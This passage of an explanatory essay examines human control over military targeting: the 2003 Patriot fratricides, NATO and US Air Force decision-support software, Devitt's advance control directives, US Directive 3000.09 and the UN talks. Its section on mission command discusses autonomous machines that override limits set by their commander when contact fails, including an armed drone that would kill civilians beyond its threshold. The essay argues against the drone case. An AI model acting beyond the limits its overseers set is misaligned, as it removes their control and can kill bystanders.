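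Having a person make the final decision on each strike may also limit how far an error spreads. Suppose 100 officers each decide on one strike, and each has an independent 2% chance of making a serious mistake. On average two strikes go wrong, and more than six almost never do. If one program decides on all 100 strikes and has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every one, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 go wrong, perhaps before anyone has looked at the first result. Real officers' mistakes are less independent than this. In 2001, for example, pilots on two aircraft carriers misread the same rule. Once engineers find a flaw in software, correcting every copy is also much easier than retraining two air wings.

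The replies apply to some strikes more than others. Cruise missiles already do the job of Ekelhof's pilot above the clouds when the target is a fixed site, and few people think that this alone puts the strike outside human control. The first premise is therefore close to true for scheduled targets, but it is false for most unanticipated ones, because the people on duty have to find out what the object is and whether the guidance fits it.

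### Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence crews have worked with automated systems and preset engagement rules for decades, so their experience is the closest existing test of what changes when a machine applies the guidance. The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. An operator must approve each launch in one mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

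On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery crew, who had about a minute to respond, believed they were under attack and fired.

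Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after computers falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not mean for them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

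The first failure began before the war, when somebody wrote a target profile that was too broad, and the crew did not correct it in the minute they had. In the second, the software treated "ready" as "fire", where a human crew might have asked whether it meant that. The automation also did what its designers wanted in the same war, when Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It added that with about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, even a very unlikely fault could be expected to kill someone.

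In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked at 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including these. They concluded that automation had gradually made the operator's part in specific decisions meaningless. An operator who spends hours supervising a machine loses track of the situation, may not understand how the machine reaches its conclusions, and then has seconds to question one. Bode and Watts want operators to understand the system, its weaknesses and the situation, and to be able to scrutinise a decision instead of trusting it. They also worry that armies have lowered the accepted standard of human control through practice, without any public debate.

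The Patriot incidents show that a person can be present without adding control. In the Tornado's case, the crew did what the computer's classification suggested, and software alone would probably have done the same. But accidents are a biased sample, because nobody counts the times an operator recognised a friendly aircraft and held fire, so the incidents don't show how often this happens. A crew with a minute to spare also has far less chance to add anything than a staff with 18 minutes.

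### When software advises and people decide

Much of the new software for fast strikes advises people rather than firing weapons. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets. A program that recommends targets to an officer fits neither definition. Just Security points out that the definitions do not clearly cover the AI agents that companies now offer for planning and testing military actions.

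Whether a machine only advises on an attack or carries it out can depend on policy. Anduril, an American company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target the drone found. Changing that policy would let the drone attack without an operator's decision, much as a switch did for the Patriot.

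NATO mostly plans to use machines for advice. Its Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future forces, is working on a project called Next Generation Targeting. The system would take in the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds, then match weapons to threats. In one example, it would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000. NATO wants to cut the time between receiving information and making a decision by more than half, and says that human judgement will remain the ultimate authority. It scheduled trials for 2026 at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in June, Bold Quest in September and the Digital Backbone Experiment in October. The published description predates these trials, so it gives goals but no results.

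Reducing the list is a smaller concern than the plan for staffing. If the software wrongly drops a launcher, the force misses a chance to attack it. Attacking a wrong entry among the remaining 1,000 could kill civilians, but people would still see those entries. NATO says the project can shrink staffs while letting them validate more targets. If 20 officers each worked ten hours a day and shared 1,000 targets a day, they would have 12 minutes per target. Half as many officers with twice as many targets would have three minutes. Some of the lost time may have gone on copying data between systems, and losing that would do no harm. But the claim that human judgement is the ultimate authority depends on what an officer can do in three minutes.

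### The Air Force's 2025 experiments

The US Air Force has tested how well software gives this kind of advice. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The first, in April, brought together serving personnel, companies and Air Force programmers for two weeks to build prototype software, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. DefenseScoop reported that each experiment dealt with one part of battle management.

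The second experiment, DASH 2, began in late July at an unclassified site of the 805th Combat Training Squadron, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.

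Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Their error rates were similar to people's, although the companies had written the code in only two weeks. About 70% of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

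In the third experiment, in September, the best of several AI tools worked faster and made fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The scenario involved several services and was of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover, which may have put the people at a disadvantage. However, real wars also include situations that nobody trained for.

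The number of options matters less than how often the top-ranked ones are wrong. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each, so if an officer had three minutes per problem, he could spend about half a second on each option. In practice he would look at the first few, because the programs ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. At a validity of 70%, roughly 90 of the 300 would be bad, but that average does not show how often the first few are wrong. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* stresses that commanders carry out only some of the options and keep the others in reserve.

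These results support the second premise for one kind of task. Given a commander's priorities and the available aircraft, a program can assign tasks faster than people can, and sometimes with fewer mistakes. A valid plan can still send a bomb to the wrong house, because deciding whether a truck is a launcher, or whether killing four bystanders would be excessive, is a separate problem.

### Writing a directive for a machine

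If people exercise much of their judgement early, one remedy is for them to exercise it more carefully and record it. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", which a commander would sign before an autonomous system goes somewhere people can't supervise it. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

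The commander would first work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. Since people can't follow a cyber defence system that acts in milliseconds, the simulation would slow it down. An undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks would run faster, because people stop paying attention. The commander would then set the options open to the machine and the conditions that trigger each one. Devitt lists nine things the directive should contain:

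- a description of the machine and its weaknesses
- the conditions in which it should work, such as terrain and weather
- the missions it may carry out and their limits
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what, from the manufacturer to soldiers on the spot
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for later review

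Much of this would improve guidance for human crews as well. NATO's sample table lists who can approve a strike, but not the conditions the table was designed for. A duty officer who knew that the criteria for launchers were written for open country would have a reason to hesitate when a launcher turned up in a town. The list of responsibilities covers the case where a programmer and a commander each assume that the other has made the moral judgement.

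Devitt also draws a useful standard from medicine, where doctors and courts give more weight to a directive if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts. By analogy, a commander who signs after one briefing, or on partial information, has not really made the decision.

The analogy's weakness is that advance care directives often don't work. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence, which the physician Sean Morrison reviewed in 2020, that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations cover every combination of illness and treatment. She concludes that armies should expect planning for confusing battlefields to be extremely difficult. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a small set of functions, and that they can't change their minds or depart from what the commander authorised.

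That last property is less comforting than she suggests. In a hospital, a doctor and often a relative read the directive and use their judgement to work out what it means for the patient in front of them. A weapon out of contact has nobody with it to do this, so Devitt's proposal relies on the document without the people who interpret it. A patient's directive also covers only the person who wrote it, while a weapon's covers anyone who fits a description. Devitt discusses a related objection, that commanders do not risk their own bodies, and replies that they risk moral injury and legal responsibility, but these risks are smaller than those faced by people near the target.

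She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, a directive should state the justification so that others can examine it. She does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable. This limited claim is hard to disagree with. Such a directive would make advance judgement easier to inspect, but her claim leaves open whether that judgement is enough.

### Command instead of control

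In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase for a looser relationship. They think "meaningful human control" demands so much supervision that it defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. They prefer to extend mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.

One analysis of mission command finds that only some of its principles carry over to machines. A machine can be competent and can weigh risks. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative carry over in part, depending on the context. Mutual trust does not carry over, because it requires shared experience and belief on both sides, and a machine does not trust its commander even if the commander has confidence in it.

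Their example is a fictional medical evacuation. A robot vehicle must take an unconscious soldier to surgery, and it offers the commander three routes. He chooses one with partial cover and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle and adds 2–3%, which is within the limit, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7%, and the message asking for permission fails because the vehicle has entered a dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted above all to save the soldier's life. The message gets through during the detour, and the commander approves.

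Most people would want the vehicle to do this, since waiting could kill the patient and the detour threatens nobody else. The same kind of decision is much worse in a weapon. Suppose an armed drone must refer any strike expected to kill more than five civilians to its commander. It finds a launcher, estimates that a strike would kill seven civilians, and loses contact. If it reasons that the commander wanted above all to stop the launcher, it attacks, and even if he approves a few minutes later, the civilians are already dead. A weapon's limit on harm has to hold when the link fails, even if the launcher gets away.

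Devitt's machine can't depart from its directive, so it might stay behind the tree while the soldier dies. The vehicle Hepworth and colleagues describe can override a limit based on the purpose behind it, as a good lieutenant would, but then the commander no longer knows which of his limits are firm. A directive could combine the two approaches by marking some limits as absolute and others as open to interpretation. Written guidance for people would benefit from the same distinction.

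Hepworth and colleagues also argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon. Even if they are right about who has to answer for a strike, their argument doesn't establish who controlled it.

### What the United States requires

American policy puts much of the human judgement before the launch. The main document is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced an edition of 2012. It does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main requirements are:

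- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The services must test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions.
- Those who authorise or use it must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.
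- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The exemption for supervised systems covers jobs like the Patriot's, where operators have the least time to think.

The American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the word "appropriate" deliberately has no fixed meaning, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. For a weapon that defends a ship against missiles, appropriate judgement could mean setting the rules and switching it on. It ought to mean a good deal more for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a city, but the directive leaves officials to decide how much.

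In 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The 90 days had not yet ended in July, according to Just Security, so the deadline fell no later than October. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). However, a commander can authorise a strike without controlling it. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

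### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, but they have struggled even to agree on what the term means. Hepworth and colleagues note that the negotiators' language has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

In 2016, countries set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which was still discussing a draft text in 2025, according to Just Security. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called in 2023 for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments had still not agreed on one in July 2026. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

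Almost everyone in the talks could accept the new phrase. A government that relies on planning can say that its commanders exercised judgement and control when they approved the target profile, the area and the time limit, and that this was appropriate to the context. A government that wants someone to look at each target can read the same phrase as requiring that. If the experts want the rules to exclude one of these readings, the text will have to specify when a person must exercise judgement and what that person must know about the target.
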